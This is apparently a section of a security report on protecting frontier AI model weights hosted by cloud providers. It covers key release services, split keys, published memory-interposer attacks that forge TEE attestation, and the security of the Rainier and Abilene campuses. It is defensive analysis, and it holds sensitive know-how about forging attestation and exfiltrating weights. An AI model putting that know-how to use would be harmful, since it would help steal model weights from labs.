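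A third arrangement is a **dedicated hardware security module** that serves only one customer. The guidance document *Deploying AI Systems Securely* recommends keeping the keys to model weights in such modules. According to Microsoft's *Validate Azure Key Vault Managed HSM keys with key attestation*, Azure customers can get cryptographic proof that a key was created inside the module and has stayed there. The proof doesn't cover who may send requests to the module. If the provider's key service can use the module to decrypt, someone who controls that service can get data keys without seeing the wrapping key.

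The lab can also keep the key **outside the provider**. AWS supports this through external key stores, in which the customer runs its own key manager and a proxy program that relays AWS's requests and can refuse them. According to AWS's *External key stores*, AWS encrypts each data key with a key of its own before the customer's key manager encrypts the result, so neither side can decrypt it alone. To decrypt it, the customer removes its layer first and AWS removes the last one, so AWS's key service handles the data key in readable form whenever the lab approves a request.

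A lab that wants to avoid this can run a release service that deals directly with each machine and sends the data key only to machines that pass attestation. The provider just carries the messages. OpenAI has stated a similar aim. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI* reported that the company wanted weights to stay encrypted until they reach verified GPUs, and OpenAI's job advertisement *Hardware Platform Security Architect* mentions a key management team. Neither source shows what OpenAI has deployed or whether its providers hold the keys.

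### One release, step by step

Suppose a server in a provider's data center has just restarted and its loader needs the weights:

1. The loader sends the lab's release service a fresh attestation report, which includes a temporary public key, along with the encrypted data key.
2. The release service checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker, that the report is new, and that debugging is off.
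3. It then applies the lab's policy. The software must be an approved version, the chip must be on the list for that site, and the site must not have exceeded its allowed number of copies.
4. If the request passes, the service decrypts the data key, encrypts it again for that server alone, sends it, and logs the release.
5. The loader uses the data key to decrypt the weights, then erases it.

*Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a NIST draft, describes a prototype that runs an encrypted AI model on sample health data in this way. In the prototype, an attestation service checks the evidence (step 2) and a separate service makes the policy decision (step 3).

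That division matters when the provider runs both. Azure will release a key from its hardware modules to an attested machine, but it relies on a token from Microsoft's attestation service, according to Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)*. Microsoft then hosts the machine, vouches for it, and stores the key. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar* says that tokens from other attestation servers may work if they follow the expected format, so a lab might be able to use its own verifier, though Microsoft would still store the key.

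### Approval by two people and split keys

Thiergart and colleagues want two people to approve sensitive operations on both the weights and the keys that protect them. They suggest enforcing this with an approval workflow or a split key. An approval workflow is software, so an administrator who can change it can bypass the two-person requirement.

Splitting the key removes that shortcut. Suppose the key is the four binary digits 1011. The lab generates four random digits, 0110, and gives them to the first person. The second person gets 1101, which has a 1 wherever the key and the random digits differ. Combining the two shares by the same rule gives back 1011. Either share alone is a string of random digits, so one share of a real 256-digit key leaves all 2^256 possible keys equally likely.

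If either person loses a share, however, the key cannot be recovered. Another method lets any two of three people recover it. The key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each person receives one point on the line. Any two points determine the line, but a single point is compatible with every possible height. The shares must still be combined somewhere, and the safest place is inside a hardware module that uses the key without displaying it.

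People can't approve every restart in a cluster where hardware fails daily. It is more practical to let the service release keys automatically when the policy allows it, and to require two people to change the policy. A lab gains very little from requiring two signatures for a release if one administrator can edit the list of approved software.

### Four incidents

The table shows what an attacker would get from four incidents under each arrangement. The last column assumes the lab's own release service.

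| Incident | Provider-managed key | Lab's key in the provider's service | Dedicated module | Lab's release service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen disk | Encrypted files | Encrypted files | Encrypted files | Encrypted files |
| Altered permission in the provider's control plane | Weights | Weights, if the attacker can also change the key's policy | Weights, if the provider's key service can use the module; otherwise encrypted files | Encrypted files |
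| Compromised running machine | Weights in its memory, plus any other files its account can read | The same, within the limits of the key's policy | The same, within the limits of the module's permissions | Weights in its memory, plus the data key if it is still there |
| Forged attestation | Nothing, because nobody checks attestation | Data key, if the policy relies on attestation and the attacker also has a permitted account | The same | Data key, unless another check stops the release |

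**Stolen disk.** Encryption at rest protects a stolen disk equally well under all four arrangements, and it also protects drives that the operator throws away without wiping. The protection is lost if someone has saved an unencrypted checkpoint or data key on the same disk.

Holding the key helps most when an attacker alters permissions. An attacker with enough authority in the control plane can grant a new account access to the files and, under the first two arrangements, to the key. The attacker may not need an insider's help. RAND cites the Storm-0558 attack on Microsoft's Outlook, in which intruders used a stolen cryptographic key to forge authentication tokens and enter the accounts of dozens of organizations. A lab's release service ignores the provider's permissions, so a forged account would get only encrypted files.

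An external key store is weaker against this attack. AWS signs every request it sends to the customer's proxy, so a request made under an altered permission would also carry a valid signature. The lab would have to spot something odd about the request and refuse it.

If an attacker compromises a running machine and controls the program that holds the decrypted weights, perhaps through a bug in the loader, none of the arrangements protects those weights. But a server may hold only a slice of a frontier model, while the data key decrypts the complete files in storage, so a data key left on the server could expose more of the model than the decrypted weights there. A lab could encrypt each slice under a different data key and send each server only the key it needs.

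An attacker who forges an attestation report with a stolen signing key, or exploits a bug in the lab's verification code, can get the data key from the release service and decrypt the files. A lab that relies on attestation alone is more exposed to this attack than one that also checks the provider's permissions. It could encrypt the weights twice, with one key in its own service and another in the provider's, so that the attacker would need both a forged report and an account with permission to use the provider's key.

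### What withdrawing a key can do

If a lab suspects its provider, it can disconnect its key service. AWS says that it then loses all access to the customer's external keys, and that anything encrypted under them becomes unreadable until the customer reconnects. If the customer never reconnects, the data cannot be recovered.

A lab that holds the wrapping key can destroy it, which helps against a thief who has copied the encrypted files and hopes to get the key later. Once the lab destroys every copy, the thief can't decrypt the files unless they already have the data key or someone breaks the cipher. Replacing the wrapping key doesn't help if the data key has leaked, because the data key still decrypts the old files.

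Withdrawing the key does not affect machines that have already loaded the model, because a server no longer needs the data key once the weights are in memory. A provider that wanted to keep the weights available for an attack could leave the server switched on. AWS notes a similar exception for its own services, some of which briefly cache data keys and can keep using them until the cache expires or the customer deactivates the resource.

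A lab could program the loader to request fresh permission every few hours and erase the weights if none arrives. This would work against an operator who controls only the host, since the operator can block the message but can't change the loader without failing attestation. It wouldn't work against someone who has taken over the loader, and it wouldn't protect weights that have already been copied elsewhere.

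RAND's condition for SL4 and SL5 in effect puts the key service inside the TEE. The key then never crosses a network, which removes one opportunity for theft. But withdrawal becomes harder, because the key sits on the operator's premises and the lab's command to destroy it has to travel over a network that the operator controls. Applying the same rule about fresh permission to the key service could help.

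### What it costs

If the lab's key service fails, running models keep working, but no machine can load a new copy. AWS promises 99.999 percent availability for keys in its standard service, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. It makes no such promise for dedicated modules or external key stores, according to AWS's *Key stores*. The lab also risks losing the key, which would make every file encrypted under it unreadable. Backup copies reduce that risk but give thieves more chances to steal the key.

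AWS expects only a small share of its customers to use external keys, and argues that for most of them the risk to availability outweighs the security benefit. It also describes all its key options as equally secure, which is true only for a customer that doesn't consider AWS a possible attacker. The availability argument is weaker for weights than for a busy database, because a database may need keys all day, while a model server needs one only when it loads the model. AWS recommends a round trip of at most 35 milliseconds to the external key manager, but even a delay several times longer would add little to a load that takes many seconds.

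After a power failure, thousands of servers could request keys at once. Suppose 10,000 servers restart, each with eight GPUs and a processor to check, for a total of 90,000 attestation reports. A service that checks 1,000 reports a second would finish in 90 seconds, but one that checks 50 a second would take half an hour, leaving an expensive cluster idle. If two people had to approve each server together, at one minute per server, they would need about a week of round-the-clock work. Egan's *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads* lists efficient attestation and key management for clusters of accelerators among the problems that still need work from security experts.

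Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline for especially risky models and connecting it only when a machine needs the weights. That would suit a small site with a fixed model. In a large training cluster, where technicians replace hardware all day, the service would rarely be offline.

Holding the keys gives attackers a new target, the lab's key release service. The service has to accept connections from the provider's data centers, verify reports from several chip makers correctly, and guard a key that opens every stored copy of the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe building such a service securely as a challenging engineering task. Amazon and Microsoft have far more experience running key services than any lab, so a lab that builds its own badly may make its weights easier to steal than if the provider held the keys. The lab can limit the damage by keeping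 no copies of the weights near the key service, so that a thief has to break into both the lab and the provider.

Hardware modules would help protect the wrapping key, but RAND considers them vulnerable to skilled state attackers, who can drill into a chip, dissolve its casing with acid, or disturb its clock and voltage to cause errors. A state may also compromise the manufacturer in advance. RAND cites Crypto AG, a Swiss company that made cipher machines. The CIA and German intelligence secretly bought the company, which gave them access to classified information from dozens of countries over many decades.

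## Do these protections survive an attacker who can touch the hardware?

A lab that guards its own wrapping key will still send the data key to any server whose attestation report appears valid. Between autumn 2025 and September 2026, university researchers published four attacks in which someone who can physically open a server forges such a report or accesses its protected memory. The equipment for each attack costs about $1,000 or less. The researchers attacked Intel and AMD processors, which Nvidia's confidential GPUs depend on.

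### The weakness in server memory

A processor keeps most of its data in memory modules, which plug into slots on the motherboard. Confidential computing encrypts the data before it leaves the processor, so the modules hold it only in encrypted form. All four attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a module and its slot. A passive interposer records the traffic, while an active one can also interfere with it.

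An attacker can learn from recordings of scrambled text without breaking the cipher, because the server chips encrypt deterministically. The same value at the same address always produces the same scrambled text. If he knows that a program will store either 0 or 1 at some address, and has already seen the scrambled text for each value there, he can tell which one it stored.

The chips also lack freshness, meaning the processor can't tell the latest data from an older version. If an account balance falls from 100 to 10 and an active interposer discards the update, the processor reads 100, which still decrypts correctly.

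Intel's earlier protection for personal computers had neither weakness, but it covered at most 512 megabytes of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel gave up the stronger encryption to protect up to a terabyte on servers.

### Four attacks

Researchers had attacked the connection between processor and memory before. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020), Lee, Jung and colleagues recorded the unencrypted memory addresses a protected program used and inferred from them what it was doing. Their equipment reportedly cost around $170,000, and some companies that relied on TEEs later argued that only a well-funded laboratory could mount such an attack.

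The table lists the four recent attacks. SGX is Intel's older TEE, which protects a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. DDR4 and DDR5 are the previous and current generations of server memory.

| Attack | Researchers | Hardware | Equipment cost | What they obtained | GPU attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | KU Leuven, Birmingham, Durham | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Under €50 | Ability to read and change SGX-protected memory; corruption or replay of encrypted data | Not reported |
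| WireTap (2025) | Georgia Tech, Purdue | Intel SGX, DDR4 | Up to about $1,000 | SGX attestation keys | Not reported |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Georgia Tech, Purdue, van Schaik LLC | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine | Undermined |
| DDRop (2026) | KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham, Google | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | $159 in parts | Contents of a TDX virtual machine; false TDX measurements | Not reported, but probably at risk |

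Neither the Battering RAM board, which KU Leuven priced at under 50 euros, nor WireTap's more expensive equipment works on the DDR5 memory in current servers. Chuang and colleagues attacked DDR5 in TEE.fail, using second-hand equipment to extract an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine. With the key, they could sign a report for any software on any computer, and Intel's verification system would accept it.

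The researchers then showed that a forged processor report also defeats the GPU's attestation. They presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own. Their test machine ran AI software with no protection and still passed both checks. A lab that relied on these checks would have sent that machine the key to the weights.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) disclosed the fourth attack in September. It uses a board that discards selected memory writes, so a protected machine keeps using old data that the attacker chose. Against TDX in its default mode, the researchers switched another virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory unencrypted and reversed the changes, and the victim showed no sign of tampering. They also started their own virtual machine and replaced its recorded measurement with that of a legitimate program, so that it passed attestation.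 The effect on AMD's chips was more limited. The researchers have published the board designs and the attack code.

RAND's OC1 attackers, who are hobbyists, could buy these tools within their $1,000 budget. They would still lack the expertise, although the published code reduces how much they need, and they would not get into a guarded data center. The obstacle for a state is therefore access to the machine, which the operator already has.

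### The chip makers' replies

Intel and AMD don't dispute the results. Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that attackers with a physical interposer are outside the scope of its memory encryption, and it assigned no vulnerability number. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) took the same position and listed the newer processors affected, from fourth-generation Xeon to Xeon 6. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations because SEV-SNP was never meant to stop physical attacks. Both companies gave the same answer to DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

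A forged processor report is enough to get around the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs, so Nvidia's position matters less than it may seem. Thiergart and colleagues say that chip makers' commercial threat models exclude physical attacks generally.

AMD responds differently when an attacker needs no physical access. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack in which a malicious cloud host skips a step in the server's startup and can then read protected memory and forge attestation reports. *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that the attack succeeded every time. AMD gave the flaw a vulnerability number and released firmware updates for three generations of processors.

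The exclusion makes sense for most customers. They worry about hackers and other tenants, and would rather have a terabyte of fast protected memory than a defense against a technician with a circuit board. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer, identifies the hypervisor as the adversary AMD designed against. But chip makers and cloud companies also promote the technology as protection from the cloud provider, which both runs the hypervisor and employs the technicians. Chuang and colleagues conclude, "Users of TEEs must ensure they trust their cloud," but a frontier lab would be using a TEE to avoid having to trust its cloud provider.

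Neither company had changed its position by September 2026, and neither could easily repair the chips now in service. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update could change how its current processors encrypt memory.

### From a forged report to stolen weights

A passive interposer is poorly suited to reading weights directly. The processor encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, so if each weight takes one byte, a block holds 16 weights and has 2^128 possible values, too many for an attacker to compile into a dictionary. An attacker can still identify values that come from a short list of possibilities, which is how Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys.

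An active interposer is more dangerous. On Nvidia's systems, decrypted weights pass through the processor's memory on their way to the GPUs. An attacker who could read that memory, as De Meulemeester and colleagues did in TDX's default mode, might copy the weights as they load, but would get only the part of the model that the server handles.

An attacker with the data key could decrypt the whole model. They can get the key with either TEE.fail or DDRop, but the two attacks work differently and a lab needs different defenses against each.

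With the TEE.fail attack, a thief can steal a usable attestation key without going near the lab's machines. He buys a server of the same type, extracts its key in his own workshop, and uses it to impersonate a machine in the data center. He would still need the encrypted weights, which the operator has. A list of approved processors blocks this attack because the thief would have to extract a key from one of them.

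**DDRop** leaves the key inside the processor and makes the processor sign a false report. The forgery works only on the machine that contains the interposer, so an attacker can't use it to impersonate a server elsewhere. But if that machine belongs to the lab's fleet, the report comes from a processor on the list, in the right building, with genuine GPUs attached. De Meulemeester and colleagues don't report a test with GPUs, but a lab's release service probably wouldn't detect the forgery.

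The attacks also differ in how long the attacker needs physical access to the server. According to De Meulemeester and colleagues, TEE.fail's equipment is bulky and slows the memory down, so someone might notice it. A thief would want to work undisturbed or take the server away. The DDRop board takes minutes to install and lets the memory run at normal speed, and the attacker does everything else through software. In an AI data center, a visit of a few minutes would look like a routine repair.

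Both attacks require control of the server's software and access to the hardware. In a cloud, the operator has both. A spy who recruited only a technician would also need to hack the host or recruit an administrator. In colocation, the landlord can reach the machines but the lab runs the software, so a corrupt landlord would also have to break into the lab's systems. This advantage of colocation would be weaker against an OC5 attacker, who could both reach the hardware and break into the lab's systems.

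*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the secret seed from which EPYC Milan, an older AMD processor, derives its attestation keys. The seed is built into the chip, so AMD can't replace it with a firmware update. A thief who has it could presumably sign reports that the firmware is current even when it isn't. A lab's safest response is to stop accepting that generation of processor.

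### The accelerator itself

None of the four attacks opens an accelerator. GPU memory sits in the same package as the processor, with no slot for an interposer, so a thief would have to cut into the package or observe it from outside. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that Nvidia's H100 leaves this memory unencrypted even in confidential mode, and that its successor, the B100, encrypts it. The package is therefore the main obstacle on an H100.

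Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so an attacker who thins the back of a packaged chip can watch its transistors switch. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* reported that a researcher used optical probing to recover part of the encrypted configuration of older AMD programmable chips. AMD again called this outside its threat model. Those chips are much simpler than a modern accelerator, so the result suggests a line of research that a well-funded state could pursue rather than a method that is ready to use.

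Side channels could also leak weights. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that inferred model weights from changes in a CPU's encrypted memory. This threatens models that run on CPUs, but a frontier model does nearly all its arithmetic on accelerators, where the same attacker would see much less. The SL5 Standard's shielded racks would hide an accelerator's radio emissions from spies outside, but an operator could put a receiver inside the shielding.

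### What would help

| Countermeasure | Stops a key taken from a machine elsewhere? | Stops an interposer in the lab's own racks? | Available for AI racks now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclosure that erases keys when opened | No | Yes, unless the attacker defeats the sensors | Apparently not as a standard product |
| Memory with integrity and freshness checks | Only if the lab rejects all older processors | Yes | No; needs new processors |
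| Inspection on arrival | No | Only boards already installed | Yes, if the operator lets the lab in |
| Cameras the tenant controls | No | Detects a visit but doesn't prevent it | Yes in colocation; by negotiation elsewhere |
| List of approved processors | Yes | No | Yes |
| Proof of location | Partly | No | In early forms |

**Enclosures.** AMD has announced Versal TR, a family of chips with a second layer of silicon bonded to the back. Its sensors detect physical attacks, and the chip won't start if someone removes or damages the layer. AMD intends these chips for defense, finance and network equipment, not as the accelerators in an AI rack. Samples are due in the second half of 2027. AMD cautions that "tamper-resistant" doesn't mean tamper-proof.

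Extending this to a rack would be difficult because technicians need to get inside, and a rack that erased its keys at every opening would have to rejoin the cluster after each repair. It would be more practical to seal the parts that hold decrypted weights or attestation keys (the processor with its memory, and the accelerators) and replace them as one unit, though a data center would then throw away more working hardware.

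Engineers know how to fix the weakness behind all four attacks. Each block of memory gets a counter that goes up whenever the processor writes to that block. The processor uses the counter in the encryption, so the same value encrypts differently each time it is written, and checks the counter on every read to detect an old copy. The counters are also stored in memory, so they need counters of their own, and so on up to one that stays inside the processor. If each counter covers eight below it, 512 megabytes of 64-byte blocks needs about 8 levels and a terabyte needs about 12. In the worst case, the processor has to check every level to read one block.

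The overhead could be lower for AI than for a database. A server that runs a finished model writes the weights once and then only reads them, so a single counter could cover a large region of memory.

TDX already has an optional mode, cryptographic integrity, that detects altered data. Intel says it helps against attacks like Battering RAM. It also stops the DDRop attacker from tampering with other customers' virtual machines. But De Meulemeester and colleagues could still forge the measurement of a virtual machine they had started themselves. A lab would accept the forged measurement and send its key, so turning on this mode would not protect the weights.

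**Inspection.** De Meulemeester and colleagues warn that someone could plant an interposer or an altered memory module while a server is in transit. Checking every machine on arrival is affordable. At ten minutes per check, a campus with 100,000 servers would need about 17,000 hours of work, or roughly eight people for a year. A trained inspector should spot an extra board in a memory slot but would probably miss a module altered internally. Installing an interposer takes minutes, so an inspection is out of date once a technician has opened the machine unsupervised.

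To monitor the hardware with cameras, the lab would have to own them and send the footage over its own connection, because the operator could edit or loop any footage it handled. The operator could still cut the connection, but the lab would notice, and its release service could stop sending keys to that room. The cameras would also need to show what technicians do inside each server, but an open lid may hide the memory slots. The lab would do better to have its own employee stand beside the technician.

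After TEE.fail, some companies that rely on TEEs began to require proof that a processor is in a reputable cloud data center. Chuang and colleagues describe this as a way to distinguish those machines from ones an attacker controls. It only works if the customer trusts the cloud company, because that company vouches for the machine. Apple's ledger of its machines at Google is a better model because Apple, the customer, keeps the list.

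Attestation alone does not show where a machine is. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and other researchers studied attested TLS, a way of setting up an encrypted connection with a TEE, and found that an attacker could divert the connection to a compromised machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported that the researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. The flaw affects the system Meta uses for private AI features in WhatsApp.

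A lab could also time a processor's replies. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond comes from at most 100 kilometers away. But the timing only shows how far away the attestation key could be. A thief who has taken the key could answer from a computer nearby, and an operator could answer from the same room.

A lab that rents machines today can therefore keep a list of approved processors and remove any whose machine goes offline without explanation or is opened unsupervised. Where hardware fails daily, the lab would have to remove machines daily and have its own staff on site check each one before relisting it.

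## What changes when a site is built for a single lab?

A lab that wants its own staff to accompany every technician has a better chance of getting access for them at a site where it is the only customer. At a shared site, the provider can refuse because other customers' machines are in the same hall. Anthropic and OpenAI each use a very large campus that other companies built and run for them.

### What the lab gains and what stays the same

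Dedicated servers in an ordinary cloud already keep other customers' programs off the lab's machines, so a single-tenant site mainly improves network and physical security. Its switches carry only the lab's traffic, which makes an unfamiliar connection easier to notice. Guards can turn away anyone who has no business with the lab, because nobody comes to repair or audit another customer's equipment.

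The provider keeps its own access to a site built for a single lab. Its administrators can still send commands to the servers, which start up using its firmware. Its warehouse still supplies replacement parts, any of which could contain an altered memory module. The campus may also share a control plane with the provider's other customers, and an intruder who breaks into that control plane doesn't need to enter the site.

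A dedicated campus also makes it easier for spies to know where to look. A technician working for a foreign state at one of Amazon's ordinary data centers would have to find out which servers hold Claude, but at a campus that runs nothing else, they could target almost any server.

### Project Rainier

Amazon owns nearly everything at New Carlisle, the Indiana campus of Project Rainier. A shell company, Razor5, bought more than 600 acres of farmland there in 2023, according to Data Center Dynamics, and the local press guessed that Amazon was behind it. Amazon owned the land by early 2024, according to Weise and Metz's 2025 New York Times report, *At Amazon's biggest data centre, everything is supersized for AI*. A contract with the City of South Bend names the subsidiary Amazon Data Services as the Amazon company behind three of the sites and refers to a non-disclosure agreement between Amazon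 and the city.

Anthropic only rents the computing power, though Weise and Metz report that its engineers worked with Amazon's on the Trainium2 chip. In its announcement, Amazon described Rainier as a cluster within EC2, the service through which it rents servers to anyone, and said it can control "every aspect of the technology stack", down to the chip's smallest components. Amazon presents this control as an advantage in speed and cost, but it also means that no other company is in a position to notice if Amazon's staff misbehave.

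Rainier extends beyond Indiana to Pennsylvania and Mississippi, according to an unnamed source cited in Albergotti's (2025) *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*. Albergotti also reported that most of the chips were answering customers' requests and that Anthropic used some of them for training in the evening. If Anthropic still works this way, Rainier can't have the air gap that the SL5 Standard requires. Even if Anthropic cut the outside connection every evening, malicious software that got in during the day could copy data overnight and send it out the next morning.

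A site with one customer can still have many people coming and going. Amazon hired four general contractors to build at the same time, and a county official told Weise and Metz that about 4,000 workers were on site in a typical week. By June 2025, bulldozers were preparing the ground for an eighth building, and Epoch AI estimates that the first seven were already operating. It expects another 14 to open around March 2028, so builders will be working near live servers for years. They presumably can't enter the finished halls, but the guards have to tell them apart from the people who can.

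### Stargate Abilene

The campus that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, involves a longer chain of companies. Lancium's role is limited to finding the land and providing the power infrastructure, according to Robb (2025), in *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*. Crusoe, a data center developer, puts up the buildings. It has a $15 billion joint venture with the asset manager Blue Owl Capital and an investment company, Primary Digital Infrastructure, according to RCR Wireless' *Crusoe secures $11.6bn for OpenAI's Stargate DC in Texas*.

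Crusoe leases the eight buildings to Oracle, according to the data center directory Baxtel. The lease runs for 15 years, according to AIM Research's *Crusoe Begins Phase Two of $15 Billion AI Data Center Buildout*. Oracle operates the site as part of its own cloud, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026), and owns the chips, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. The Financial Times, quoted in Siegler's *The Stargate Data Center Layer Cake*, put Oracle's spending on Nvidia chips for the site at about $40 billion. In September 2026, Oracle said it had delivered six of the eight buildings.

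A spy could infiltrate more companies at Abilene than at New Carlisle, but no single company at Abilene controls everything. Oracle has the chips, and Nvidia holds the keys that certify them. Oracle's administrators and technicians are the main concern, because they work on the servers every day. A financier such as Blue Owl probably has no staff in the data halls.

OpenAI decided not to expand at Abilene, and Crusoe is now constructing two buildings and a 900-megawatt power plant next to the campus for Microsoft, according to WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026). Microsoft owns about 27 percent of OpenAI and is unlikely to steal its weights, but the project brings more contractors and vehicles to the same tract of land.

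A winter storm early in 2026 disrupted the site's liquid cooling and took several buildings offline for days (Tom's Hardware, *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*, 2026). In an emergency like this, repair crews have to get in quickly, and guards are under pressure to admit contractors they have never seen. A spy could prepare to pose as one of them during the next cold spell.

### What outsiders don't know

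Amazon's announcement covers Rainier's chips, cooling and power use, and leaves out security. Neither Amazon nor Anthropic seems to have described the campus's security elsewhere. Reporters covering Abilene have mostly written about financing, power and schedules. Company announcements and major press reports leave these questions open for both campuses:

- Who employs the guards, and can the lab overrule them?
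- Do the lab's own employees work in the data halls?
- Does the campus have its own control plane?
- Do the walls or racks block radio signals?
- Who vets the technicians?
- Does the contract let the lab inspect the building, the entry logs and the spare parts?

The companies have good reason to keep security details from attackers, so their silence isn't evidence of weak security. But a spy can learn a lot from public sources. Epoch AI worked out Abilene's construction schedule from satellite and drone images, company statements and regulatory filings. One filing, an air permit application for the first two buildings, includes blueprints. Keeping the security arrangements secret probably hinders a lab's customers and regulators more than it hinders a major intelligence service.

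### What to settle before construction

A lab that commissions a campus can ask for things that it would struggle to get later.

| What the lab asks for | Why it belongs in the design | What the lab can do after opening |
|---|---|---|
| Shielded walls, floors and ceilings | Builders have to seal the barrier around every door, pipe and cable | Empty the hall and rebuild it |
| Shielded racks | Shielding changes a rack's size, weight and cooling | Wait until the operator replaces the chips |
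| A separate administrative network | It needs its own cables, switches and control room | Ask the operator to rewire a working cluster |
| Inspection during construction | Inspectors can look inside a wall only before builders close it | Scan the finished walls and hope to find everything |
| A list, approved by the lab, of who may enter | The operator can hire and screen people for this site | Reopen the contract and replace staff who fail the screening |
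| The lab's own guards | They need a guardroom, a door they control and their own camera lines | Add them, if the operator agrees |

The best-known case of tampering during construction is the US embassy in Moscow, where inspectors in the 1980s found listening devices that Soviet workers had built into the structure of the new building. It would be hard to inspect work that closely on a site with four contractors and thousands of people working at once, as at New Carlisle.

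The lab also has to decide which threat is its top priority before architects draw the walls. Thiergart and colleagues apply only some of the rules for classified rooms, and they choose those rules according to that priority.

An operator could agree to guards and access lists at any time, but the lab has the most bargaining power before it signs. In April 2026, Amazon announced that Anthropic would spend more than $100 billion on its cloud technologies over ten years. Anthropic could have made security terms a condition of that deal, but whether it did isn't public. OpenAI had less direct influence at Abilene, because it rents from Oracle, which rents from Crusoe. To get a shielded wall, OpenAI would have had to persuade Oracle to ask Crusoe for one.

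Large tenants can shape what their hosts build. Anthropic's engineers, for example, influenced the design of a chip. When Anthropic (2025) announced data centers in Texas and New York with the cloud company Fluidstack, it called them custom built, with a focus on "maximizing efficiency for our workloads", but didn't mention custom security features.

Labs still have time to make some of these requests. Work on the 14 new buildings at New Carlisle had barely begun in mid-2026. The walls at Abilene are up, but Nvidia has planned new generations of chips for 2026, 2027 and 2028, so Oracle could replace the racks there several times during a 15-year lease. OpenAI could ask for shielded racks or encrypted links each time.

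Engineers may also be able to add some protections after a site is built. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, proposes such defenses for checking compliance with a future treaty in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026). Inspectors would intercept the traffic to and from AI chips, and the added defenses would stop the site's owner from communicating through hidden channels. A lab could want similar equipment to stop weights from leaking through the same channels. But this is only a proposal, and inspectors would have a government's authority to install the equipment, while a lab renting the site would have to rely on its contract.

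### RAND's design for a secure inference data center

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, describes a site that only runs finished models, so its designers can leave out every feature inference doesn't need. RAND intends the site to meet SL5.

The design divides the system into separate parts connected by data diodes, links that carry data in only one direction. A diode can be an optical fiber with a light source at one end and a detector at the other. No software bug can reverse it, because the receiving end has nothing to transmit with. The receiver also can't confirm that a message arrived, so the sender has to repeat messages or add error-correcting data.

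A simple version of such a site might work like this:

1. An outer computer receives a user's request and checks its format.
2. A diode carries the request to the inner machines, which hold the weights.
3. The inner machines run the model. They have no other connection to the outside.
4. A second diode carries the answer out through a device that accepts only messages of an approved form and size.

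A thief with access to the inner machines would have to smuggle the weights out in the answers the site sends. To prevent abuse of such crossings, RAND proposes formal verification, a mathematical proof that the rules for passing messages between parts never allow a forbidden one. Strict limits on the size of answers also help. If the site sends 1,000 answers an hour of at most 8 kilobytes each, at most 8 megabytes leave every hour. Stealing a 2-terabyte model would then take about 28 years, even if every answer consisted entirely of stolen weights.

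Like Amazon's proofs for Nitro, this one assumes that the hardware works correctly, so RAND extends the method from the overall concept down to the circuits of the most critical components. It keeps those components small because engineers can't prove much about complicated ones.

Comer and Young, one of whom works at RAND, made similar choices in their March 2026 slides. Their site tolerates delays, runs intermittently and restricts which physical goods may enter. Running intermittently makes it much easier to escort technicians. If a site has 1,000 servers and one fails each day, technicians who came once a month would find about 30 dead servers, or 3 percent of the total. The loss would be larger if each copy of the model needed several servers, but spares could cover it. The lab would supervise 12 visits a year instead of 365.

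RAND says developers could build these sites now from proven technology, but it also recommends that they start on detailed design and prototyping, which suggests that the separate parts are proven but the complete system isn't. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published a month earlier, lists an accelerator that can only run inference as work still to be done. The weights would sit in their own area of the chip, and fixed pathways would keep them out of the area for inputs and outputs. The chip would have no general-purpose commands that an attacker could combine to copy the weights.

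The agenda also calls for new specifications for tamper resistance against OC5 attackers, including sensors that detect intrusion, automatic erasure of secrets, and protection against attacks that measure a chip's power use or radio emissions. The current standard for cryptographic hardware, FIPS 140-3, wasn't written with state attackers explicitly in mind.

Both documents can be right if RAND's site relies on keeping attackers away from the chips, so that ordinary chips are good enough. On a provider-run site, the provider would then have to keep the attackers away.

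RAND admits that the restrictions make the design unsuitable for general use. A lab could use such a site for its most dangerous model, but not for a public chatbot.

### Does design matter more than ownership?

A site's design matters more than its ownership for stopping a remote hacker. A lab that owns an ordinary data center still has administrators with network access, and an attacker who takes over one of their accounts may be able to copy the weights. At RAND's type of site, the same attacker would have no account to log in to from outside, even if a provider owned and ran the site.

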